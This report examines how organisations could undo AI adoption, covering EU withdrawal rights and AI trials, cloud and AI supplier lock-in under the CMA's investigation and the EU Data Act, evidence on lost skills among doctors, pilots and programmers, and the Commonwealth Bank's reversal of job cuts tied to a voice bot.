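European lawmakers have kept the ordinary default and tried to make withdrawing easier. The 2023 directive that lets buyers of financial services ask for a human also covers online sales in general. According to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, traders have had to display an easily found withdrawal function on their websites and apps since 19 June 2026. Customers first state that they wish to withdraw and then confirm it. Previously, consumers often had to take steps such as searching for forms and writing their own emails, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*.

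The withdrawal button was also meant to make more people aware of the 14-day right to withdraw, according to Mondaq's *EU introduces mandatory withdrawal button for online consumer contracts*. The button is not required for contracts made by telephone or email, or for made-to-order and perishable goods.

Halm (2026), in *Widerrufsbutton?*, reports a check that found almost one in three German online shops lacked the required withdrawal button. There seem to be no figures yet on whether more people withdraw where the button exists. It should help those who have decided to withdraw and dread the paperwork, but it will do less for those who never think about the purchase again.

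A German case shows how a shop's own returns process can obscure the legal right of withdrawal. *Rücksendung ohne Widerruf* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a web page on which the clothing chain C&A promised to explain everything about returns but did not mention that right. According to the page, C&A accepted only unworn items with the original label. The legal notice was in the general terms and conditions. A customer who had cut off the label could easily have concluded that it was too late to return the item. A court in Düsseldorf ordered C&A to mention the right on the returns page.

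### AI trials and pilots

Free trials and pilots offer a similar chance to reconsider AI, but they differ in what happens if nobody acts and in how much people can learn before the deadline.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | What people can know by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Right to cancel before delivery | The contract stands | The terms and rival offers |
| Contract that lapses unless confirmed | The contract ends | The terms and rival offers |
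| Right to return goods | The buyer keeps and pays for the goods | How the product works in the first days |
| Free AI trial that becomes a paid subscription | Payments begin | How the AI performs in the first weeks |
| AI pilot that needs a new decision to continue | Use of the AI ends | How the AI performs while people can still do the work |

A free trial may use up the legal right to withdraw. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Sofatutor, an online learning platform whose free trial turned into a paid subscription. It held that customers have the right to withdraw only once, when they start the trial, provided the company has made the later price clear. If the trial lasts 30 days, the 14-day withdrawal period ends more than two weeks before the first payment.

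These arrangements help only if people learn the important facts in time. Consumer Affairs Victoria found that 24 percent of buyers had second thoughts, many of them long after the period had ended. One couple paid about A$8,000 for an educational program that their children later lost interest in. The mother said ten days would not have been enough to judge it. Another buyer thought a month was a fair time to test software.

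Two weeks with an AI assistant should be enough to show that it is slow, misreads common requests or annoys the staff. Rarer faults take longer to find. If a fault has a 5 percent chance of being found in any month, the chance of finding it is about 2.5 percent in two weeks, 14 percent in three months and 46 percent in a year. But a longer period can also make people less likely to act. Santos Silva and García-Micó cite studies in which consumers used a right of withdrawal more when they had less time, perhaps because a distant deadline encourages people to put things off.

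Even a long pilot, like the benefits office's trial, won't expose problems that appear only after experienced staff have left or lost their skills. A successful pilot can start that loss by giving managers a reason to stop training people.

The comparison with cooling-off periods also fails because the doorstep rules protect people from decisions made under pressure, whereas a hospital or government department may spend months choosing an AI system. Such an organisation is more like the Victorian housebuilders' customers, whose doubts led them to withdraw before they signed. A few days to cancel after signing would add little, and low use of that right would provide almost no evidence of whether the organisation had considered the purchase properly.

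A buyer who cancels a doorstep sale also ends up roughly where they started, while an organisation that drops an AI system after reassigning its staff has to rebuild what it had. The householder who cancels is the person who would have paid. But when a lender tests scoring software, the lender decides whether the trial has gone well, and applicants rejected because of their scores have no contract to cancel.

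## How hard is it for an organisation to leave an AI or cloud supplier?

An organisation that drops an AI system has to rebuild its old way of working and also leave its supplier. The supplier may hold its data, its other software may depend on the supplier's product, and the contract may have two years left. Most organisations get their AI through the cloud, which means they rent computing power from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and use it over the internet. Researchers know much more about leaving cloud suppliers than about leaving AI suppliers, largely because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years investigating the cloud market.

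Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch cloud provider each year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Large customers often use a second provider but still spend most of their cloud budget with the first. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each have 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage.

Customers praised the providers' quality and innovation, so they may be content. But AWS and Microsoft have for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. If the risk of losing customers had kept the two companies in check, those profits should have shrunk. The CMA concluded that competition was not working well, and calculated that prices only 5 percent too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year. Switching costs don't fully explain the high profits, since new rivals also have to pay for data centres before they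 can compete.

### What keeps cloud customers where they are

Cloud providers charge customers *egress fees* to move data out of their systems. They also build their own databases, login systems and programming tools, so software written for one cloud may need rewriting before it runs on another. Engineers used to Amazon's products have to learn Microsoft's if their organisation switches. Customers complained that providers explain too little about how to work around these differences.

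Microsoft's licensing terms also make it harder for organisations that rely on programs such as Windows Server to leave its cloud. Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for this software than it charges its own cloud customers, and in most cases customers can't transfer licences they already own to AWS or Google. An organisation that leaves Microsoft's cloud but keeps using its software may therefore pay more for it.

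The CMA objected to some commercial ties, but not to the discounts that many customers get for promising to spend a certain amount with one provider. These agreements influence where customers run their software, but the CMA found that rivals could still compete for the business at a profit.

Moving to another supplier can take a long time. A large supermarket told the CMA that even its simplest applications would take more than a month to move, and the most complex over a year. A financial institution expected a switch to take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees. Start-ups can sometimes move within weeks, though one customer who had expected the work to take a month needed about three.

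### The data-transfer fee in proportion

Spending on egress fees is a poor guide to how much they matter, because it can be low either when the fees are trivial or when they are high enough to stop customers from moving their data. The CMA's *Appendix M* therefore estimates what British customers would have paid to move all their data at once. It multiplies the amount of data each customer stores by the provider's list price and compares the result with the customer's annual cloud spending.

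An imaginary company that spends $100,000 a year on cloud services and stores 100,000 gigabytes would pay $4,496 to move all its data out under the price list the CMA uses to illustrate its method. The first 100 gigabytes are free, the next 50,000 cost 5 cents each ($2,500), and the remaining 49,900 cost 4 cents each ($1,996). The total is 4.5 percent of one year's spending, or 1.5 percent a year over a typical three-year contract.

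The company is fairly typical. The CMA published its results only as ranges, to protect confidential data. Spread over three years, the average fee was no more than 5 percent of annual spending. If customers had paid the whole fee in one year, it would have been 5 percent or less of that year's spending for 70 to 90 percent of them, depending on the provider. The smallest customers faced the highest fees in proportion to their spending. These estimates leave out discounts, which would lower them, and repeated transfers during a move, which would raise them.

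Suppose the move also takes six months of work by one engineer, who earns $100,000 a year, and the company runs both systems side by side for three months.

| Cost of leaving | Amount | Share of one year's cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fee | $4,496 | 4.5% |
| Engineer's time | $50,000 | 50% |
| Running both systems | $25,000 | 25% |
| Total | $79,496 | 79.5% |

For an organisation to recover this cost within three years, a rival would have to be about 26.5 percent cheaper. If the current provider waived the fee, the rival would still have to be 25 percent cheaper.

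The fee is a bigger problem for a company that wants to keep using a second supplier, perhaps as insurance. If the imaginary company sent a fifth of its data to another cloud every month, it would pay $995 each time, about 12 percent of its monthly bill. Providers told the CMA that few customers move that much data. The CMA replied that customers might be moving so little because of the fees.

### Free switching and its few users

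In early 2024 the three largest providers stopped charging departing customers to transfer their data out. Google announced its programme on 11 January, the day the EU's Data Act came into force, and AWS and Microsoft followed in March. The CMA's *Appendix N* reports that few customers took up the offer. AWS called interest insignificant relative to its more than half a million customers. Google had to exclude some requests because the customers only wanted to close a billing account and had no data to move.

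AWS took the low uptake of programmes that let departing customers avoid fees as a sign that customers were satisfied. Microsoft argued that many more customers would have used the programmes if the fees had been a real barrier. The CMA considered the evidence inconclusive, because the cost of rewriting software might have deterred customers anyway, some might not have known about the programmes, and others might have been waiting for their contracts to end.

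The refund terms were also discouraging. Customers had to apply in advance and generally finish moving within 60 days, although many moves take months. Microsoft's customers had to leave its cloud completely, cancel every subscription, and then make a second request for the refund. AWS and Google calculated the refund as if customers would move their data only once, but customers who run two systems during a move may have to transfer some of it repeatedly. AWS turned down some applicants because they had already started moving, which suggests these customers learned of the offer late.

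AWS defended the 60-day limit as twice the 30 days in EU law and gave two examples of quick moves. The CMA rejected both examples as irrelevant; one was a customer moving *into* AWS from its own computers.

Hogg and Bulla argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (2026) that the waivers have had little practical effect. They cite a report for the European Commission that put one-off transfer costs below 1 percent of yearly cloud spending, and they think regulators should focus on how providers bundle their products. That is probably right for most customers, since a $4,500 waiver won't persuade a company to move if moving costs about $80,000. The CMA still had reason to pursue the fees, which are a bigger burden for small customers and those with unusually large amounts of data.

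### The Data Act and the British commitments

The Data Act gives EU customers a legal right to switch providers. Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge them no more than the cost of the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. Since September 2025, a similar limit has applied to charges for moving data between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time. The Act also forbids "technical, contractual and organizational obstacles" to switching, as Tech Policy Press notes.

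Under the EU Data Act, a provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. It should normally complete the move within another 30 days, but can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. The Act does not count early termination penalties as switching charges, so a customer with two years left on a fixed contract may owe a large penalty for leaving even if it pays nothing to move its data. The European Commission has also proposed exempting many customised services under older contracts from most of the switching rules, which could affect AI systems adapted for one customer.

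In Britain, the CMA's investigators recommended in July 2025 that the agency consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have allowed it to impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board instead chose voluntary commitments, listed in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March. Both companies extended the period for free switching to 180 days and now also offer it to customers who leave only one service. They agreed to write these terms into British contracts and to charge no more than cost when customers move data between clouds they use side by side.

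The board reviewed progress six months later, and on 16 October 2026 the CMA announced that AWS and Microsoft had made switching easier but still had more to do. According to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026), they had begun connecting their data centres directly to those of rivals and were offering AI tools to help customers move. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between them. Stanciuc adds that it plans another update in spring 2027. A full investigation into the cloud market remains possible, according to *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (Reuters, 2026).

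Stanciuc doesn't give a new switching rate, so it isn't clear whether more customers have left. The CMA was still collecting evidence in the autumn. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) describes a questionnaire, due by 3 December, that asked how easily developers could change cloud services.

| Barrier | What AWS and Microsoft have done | What a departing British customer still faces |
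|---|---|---|
| Egress fees | Free transfers for up to 180 days | Any penalty for ending the contract early |
| Incompatible features | Direct links between data centres; a process for requesting technical changes | Rewriting software and rebuilding login systems |
| Staff skills | AI tools that help with the move | Retraining staff or hiring new ones |
| Microsoft's licences | No material progress by March 2026 | Higher prices for some Microsoft software on rival clouds |

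The licences became part of a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, which the CMA opened in May 2026. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that market, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the CMA also intends to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft rejects the proposal and says all its products are open to working with others.

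### What ties a customer to one AI supplier

An organisation that uses AI through a cloud provider faces all the usual difficulties of leaving a cloud provider and some new ones. It will have written *prompts* (the instructions it gives the model) and tests to check the answers. It may have paid for *fine-tuning*, further training of a model on the organisation's own examples. It may also use *agents*, AI systems that work with other software to carry out tasks in several steps and may store information from earlier work.

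| Tie | What the customer can take along | What it has to redo or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | The text | Adjusting the prompts and checking the new model's mistakes |
| Fine-tuning | Its own training examples | The training, if the old model is proprietary |
| Stored memory | Records that the supplier lets it export | Getting the new agent to find and use them properly |
| Connected tools | Connections built to a shared standard | Other connections, logins and permissions |
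| Security approval | Its own rules and risk assessments | Checks on the new supplier and its handling of data |
| Bundled contracts | Usually nothing before renewal | Discounts and money it has already committed |

Prompts don't always work as well on another supplier's model, even though they are only text and look like the easiest part of a system to move. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that small changes in layout could alter one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that a layout's success with one model was a poor guide to its success with another. Current models are less sensitive to such details, but an organisation that switches still has to find out where the new model makes different mistakes.

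Fine-tuning a supplier's model makes it harder to leave. The Data Act entitles customers to export their data but excludes the supplier's intellectual property, which probably includes a fine-tuned version of a proprietary model. A customer can avoid this by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on any suitable computer.

Security approval can take longer than the technical work. A hospital that changes the model behind its note-taking software may have to check where the new supplier stores recordings, who can access them, and whether the supplier may use them for training. If the hospital's privacy committee meets once a month, better software does little to speed up these checks.

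Contracts could become the strongest tie to a supplier. The CMA found in 2025 that AI had a limited influence on customers' choice of cloud, but expected that influence to grow. Hogg and Bulla worry that cloud companies will use AI models to keep customers, by offering discounts or early access to the best models. They also see a move towards more choice, since OpenAI now offers its models on Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's.

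### How quickly developers change models

Usage data suggest that many developers aren't locked in. Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies through a single interface, in *Demand for LLMs*. New models gained users rapidly after release, and their use levelled off within weeks. Many applications used several models at once. On a service like this, switching models can require changing little more than the model name in the code.

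OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since easy switching is one of the main reasons to use it. A developer who moves to a newer model from the same company also hasn't changed supplier. Fradkin found that some releases mainly took users from existing models while others mostly brought in new use, and concluded that models differ enough for suppliers to keep some power over prices.

Even so, leaving an AI supplier can be much easier than leaving a cloud supplier. An application that uses a model to summarise documents needs no long migration. AI suppliers also retire old models regularly, so customers need to know how to test a replacement and can run the same tests on a competitor's model.

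Agents are harder to replace, but shared standards are reducing some of the work. AWS and Microsoft have adopted the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to data and tools, and A2A, which lets agents from different companies work together. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering needed to switch, at least somewhat. Coding agents have improved greatly since customers gave the CMA their estimates, so a move that would once have taken a year may now take much less time. But they can't end a contract or give the new supplier security approval.

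There seem to be no comparable figures for organisations whose agents have built up memories and permissions over years. A developer using a model for simple requests can often leave in an afternoon, but leaving is probably harder for these organisations, as it is for the cloud customers.

### Changing supplier without leaving AI

A lender that replaces one scoring model with another has not reversed its adoption of AI. The woman in Lyon would still get an automated refusal from a different company's software. Frequent changes of model therefore show that organisations can leave a supplier, but not that they can do without AI.

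The imaginary benefits office shows how these options differ. Its software had a 30 percent chance of failing and losing the office 30 units, and going back to caseworkers cost 12 units. Suppose two-thirds of failures come from a faulty product, which the office could fix by switching suppliers at a cost of 3 units. The other third come from automating the work at all, perhaps because some claimants' circumstances don't fit any set of standard questions.

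If the office always changes supplier when that would help, the right to do so adds 0.2 × (30 − 3) = 5.4 to the value of adoption. The right to return to caseworkers also added 5.4 if the office was certain to use it, so adoption is worth 3.4 on average with either right. But an office that can only change supplier still has a 10 percent chance of losing the full 30.

Easy switching also gives the office less reason to keep its caseworkers. Before the office could change supplier cheaply, being able to return to caseworkers was worth 5.4. Now it needs them only for failures that no supplier can fix, so they add 0.1 × (30 − 12) = 1.8. If keeping enough practised caseworkers costs 3, the office would have paid for them before but will now let them go. This saving makes sense on the office's own figures, even if claimants bear most of the loss when automation fails.

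Competition between suppliers also discourages organisations from returning to human work, because it makes AI cheaper by comparison. Managers can respond to each failure by trying the next model, which may well be better, and so never seriously consider going back. If many organisations let their experienced staff go for these reasons, a fault shared by all the leading models or a court ruling against a particular use of AI would leave them all without a fallback at once.

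The rules on switching were not meant to keep organisations able to work without AI. The CMA expects easier movement between clouds to support greater adoption of technology, especially advanced AI. The providers' free-switching programmes cover customers who move back to their own computers, but those customers can keep running AI there. Neither the Data Act nor the British commitments require an organisation to keep staff who can do the work without AI.

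## Can people still do the work after the AI is removed?

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI in three ways. Experienced workers get out of practice. Newcomers never learn the job, because the AI has always done the hard part. The organisation may also give up the posts, records and procedures that the old method needed, and then even skilled people can't simply return to it. Each loss makes going back harder, but the three losses build up at different speeds and need different remedies.

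| Loss | How quickly it builds up | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers get out of practice | Within months, for some skills | Practice |
| Newcomers never learn | Over years, as they replace people who knew the old method | Full training, and somebody able to give it |
| The organisation gives up posts, records and procedures | As soon as managers cut them | Recruitment, and rebuilding the old system |

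### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts get out of practice comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The clinics then used the AI only on some days, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

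Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, although its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

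The before-and-after design is a bigger problem, because other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with AI, up from 795. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that busier, more tired doctors may have found less. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, so they couldn't check whether examinations had become more rushed.

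The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that other measures did not clearly fall. Doctors found 0.54 adenomas per examination before and 0.43 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06.

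In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 22.4 percent of examinations without AI and 25.3 percent with it. Even the rate with AI was lower than the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had AI. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less vigilant that the AI's help didn't make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain much of the apparent loss of skill.

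Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating in a letter replying to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' skills had declined.

Two studies with more examinations did not find a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after it. Three of them got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI. Their rate was 36.3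 percent afterwards, but nearly all of the remaining gain arose because the doctors who had found the most polyps at the start did most of the later examinations.

This is the closest medicine has come to testing a return to work without AI, and the result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The figures for the experienced doctors are compatible with a later detection rate of about 23 to 31 percent, and a fall to 23 would be nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to get out of practice.

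To reconcile the two results, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without AI while they still use it on other patients, as in Poland, and recover after it is removed. A Japanese study gives some reason to doubt this. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre where half of the examination units had AI. The doctors, who numbered 53 according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), maintained their detection rate in examinations without AI for three years, and those with the best earlier records improved. The study was not randomised and left out examinations by novices.

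A large, rapid loss of skill therefore looks unlikely to be widespread among experienced doctors. There could still be a smaller loss, or one that occurs only in hurried clinics.

### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and research on them shows which skills are most at risk. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. Most still flew well by hand, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off.

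The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that computers normally do for them. They had to navigate with older radio equipment, which none of them practised using. Nearly all could still operate it, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to break off a landing, three went below the minimum permitted altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do about it. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until an alarm warned that the aircraft was about to stall.

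Mengelkoch and colleagues had already found the same division in a study published in 1971. They trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to track the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the 16 pilots and no comparison group that had always flown without automation, so their study can't show how much better the pilots used to be. Still, the pattern is discouraging for office work, which consists almost entirely of the kind of skill that faded. A caseworker who has not assessed a claim for a year can still read the form, but may have forgotten which rule to check next or lost the habit of noticing when two documents contradict each other.

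Practice doesn't always help. Pilots who sometimes rehearsed strange instrument readings at their airline handled the failures in the test no better than those who never did, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. Attention may matter as much. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the test made more navigation errors, and Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing on ordinary flights. If so, employees who think through each of an AI's recommendations may keep skills that colleagues who merely approve them lose. But the researchers question how well people can learn to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

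### Workers who never learn

Those doctors and pilots had learned their jobs before the automation came. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people learn something with AI from the start. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everybody then took a quiz without AI.

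The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower, on average, on a 27-point quiz. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the others had learned from their own mistakes. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and only one with it. Programmers with more than seven years of experience also scored lower if they had used AI, so this loss can affect anybody whose job changes after the AI has arrived, not only beginners.

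How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference to their scores. Four programmers handed all of the coding to it. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Seven others asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may already have been keener to learn.

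The experiment took about an hour, and nobody needed to know Trio for their job. The assistant was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which require much less from the user, to harm learning more. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells such agents, so the finding, if anything, went against its commercial interests.

Organisations that plan to keep their staff in practice by having them work without AI may struggle to get them to comply. In one of the researchers' trial runs, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In another, with stricter instructions, about a quarter did.

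School students show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who could use GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, then 17 percent worse on an exam that everyone took without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutor that guided students through their own work largely avoided this harm.

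AI use may partly damage people's motivation. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people did reading problems, about half of them with AI at first. After the researchers took the AI away, that half solved 76 percent of the last three problems, while the others solved 89 percent and skipped fewer. People who have stopped trying may recover sooner than people who don't know how to do the task, but the researchers didn't test this group again later.

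Other studies have found no harm, or even a benefit. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it but left their own skills unchanged afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The AI never did the task for them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's later performance likewise depended less on how often they had asked for help than on how much reasoning they had continued to do themselves.

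In a workplace, this loss spreads through staff turnover. If 15 percent of the benefits office's caseworkers leave each year and their replacements learn the job with the software, after five years only 44 percent of the staff will ever have assessed a claim without it, and after ten years only 20 percent. This happens even if nobody forgets anything, and the office's results may look excellent throughout. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls what can happen to such newcomers "never-skilling". Managers may not find out in time. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI can hide a trainee's lack of skill until somebody removes the AI.

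### How quickly skills come back

People generally relearn things faster than they first learned them. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s with lists of nonsense syllables, and it probably holds for assessing claims or reading scans. It's unclear how much faster people would relearn such work, because there seems to be no study of people who returned to doing a job themselves after years of letting AI do it.

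The Norwegian colonoscopy study comes closest to answering this question, but its evidence is limited. The experienced doctors' final examinations took place an average of about four months after the ones with AI, and by then the doctors were performing about as well as they had at the start. They may have lost some skill and regained it, or they may never have lost any. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't test the doctors without AI during the months they were using it.

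Newcomers never learned the old skill, so they need the full training. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees got better at finding adenomas after more than 140 supervised colonoscopies. The supervisor must be a doctor who already has the skill. While some experienced staff remain, they can train the rest. Once they have all left, the organisation has to hire teachers from elsewhere, and its competitors may have let theirs go too. The cost of reversal may therefore jump when the last few experienced people retire, rather than rise by the same amount each year as it did in the benefits office's table.

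### Lost posts, records and procedures

Suppose the benefits office had 100 caseworkers and kept 20 after the software took over. If the office then has to remove the software, and those 20 have become a fifth less productive through lack of practice, they can handle 16 percent of the old workload. Retraining them would raise that to 20 percent. The office would have to hire people to handle the other 80 percent. Where AI has replaced most of the staff, lack of practice is a small part of the problem. The colonoscopy studies could not have shown this, because a doctor still had to do every examination.

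The old method may also have relied on things nobody thought worth keeping. Caseworkers' notes explained why they had believed a claimant, but the software may have stored only a score. The manual may predate several changes in the law. Experienced staff may have known which employers to ring about a missing payslip and never written the numbers down.

Cyberattacks show hospitals how much a manual fallback requires. On 3 June 2024, hackers attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals. The attack had nothing to do with AI, and the laboratories still had their scientists and most of their equipment, but they could no longer send results to the wards electronically. The hospitals went back to paper, and porters carried blood results by hand. Managers asked medical students to volunteer for shifts of up to 12 hours.

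Staff also could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so the hospitals used more type O blood, the safest choice when there is no time for matching. Within a week, the national blood service was appealing for donors. Over the following months, the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

So the hospitals needed more than people who remembered how to do the work. They also needed extra people, because the manual method was slower, as well as paper forms, a way to move results around the building, and larger supplies of a scarce type of blood. Even with all this, they treated fewer patients. They could tolerate this because they expected their computers back. A hospital that returned to manual work permanently would have to treat the normal number of patients and could not depend on volunteers. However,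 an organisation that chooses to withdraw its AI can usually pick the date and run both systems for a while, which the London hospitals could not do.

### When going back would do harm

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few firms would benefit if their accountants could still add long columns of figures by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues think something similar may be happening in colonoscopy, where doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps can focus more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They call this skill reallocation, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

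If the AI is better than the people it replaced, removing it may also harm someone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. On that figure, a hospital that gave up its AI would find adenomas in about 81 fewer patients per 1,000. But the benefit varies. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI. It also did not significantly improve detection at expert centres treating people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer, according to AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

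The size of the AI's advantage also depends on whom it is compared with. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the control groups of those trials had already lost some skill by using AI on other patients. In the Polish clinics, doctors using AI did 2.9 points better than unassisted doctors in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than the same doctors had done before it arrived. If lost skill explains the difference, a hospital that removed the AI could recover part of what it gave up as its doctors practiced without it. The Polish comparison is too weak to show whether lost skill is the cause.

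The case for maintaining the old method is weaker when the AI has a large, well-measured advantage over it, especially if switching suppliers would fix the most likely failure. It is also weaker when people can relearn the skills in a week or the organisation can easily hire people who have them.

The case for keeping people in practice is not much weaker when the AI is good, if a court might ban the system or an attack might disable it overnight. The better the AI is, the less doctors will have practised without it, but patients in a hospital that has just lost its AI need a doctor who has kept up those skills.

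Organisations also need some of the old skills to notice that an AI is failing. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in finding faults, which people supervising AI-written code have to do. A benefits office whose staff can no longer assess a claim may not notice that its software wrongly refuses people in unusual circumstances, even if the software is more accurate on average than the caseworkers were. Lost skills would then make the office less likely to try to reverse a failed adoption, as well as making the reversal harder if it tries.

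Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and so does *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. Where the AI really is better, this practice can harm patients. If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without the AI, and its advantage is 8.1 percentage points, they would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Simulators avoid that harm, though the pilots' results suggest that the exercises would have to include faults the trainees have not seen before. For the Lynch patients at expert centres, where the AI added little or nothing, doctors could practise on real examinations with almost no harm to anyone.

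## When has AI adoption been reversed, and what made that possible?

Five organisations that fully or partly reversed their use of automation between 2020 and 2025 still had the staff, records or software they needed to do so. They differed in who forced the decision, how long it took and how much AI remained afterwards.

### Two companies that kept their AI

In June 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs.

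The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* gives the staff's side of what followed. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced the number of calls, but staff said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The bank would not disclose its call figures, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

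The bank backed down in August, days before the next hearing. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant, and it apologised to the staff, who could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take a payout. The bank doesn't appear to have published the cost of the reversal, but it was probably very low, because the 45 jobs were less than 2 percent of its roughly 2,400 contact-centre posts and it reversed the cuts about a month after announcing them. If it had waited until those staff left, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while calls were rising.

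The bank reversed the job cuts but apparently kept the bot, since neither its statement nor the union's account mentions withdrawing it. Microsoft, which supplies the technology, says that by 2026 a newer AI platform was handling more than two million of the bank's customer conversations a month by voice and text. It does not say what happened to the 2025 bot.

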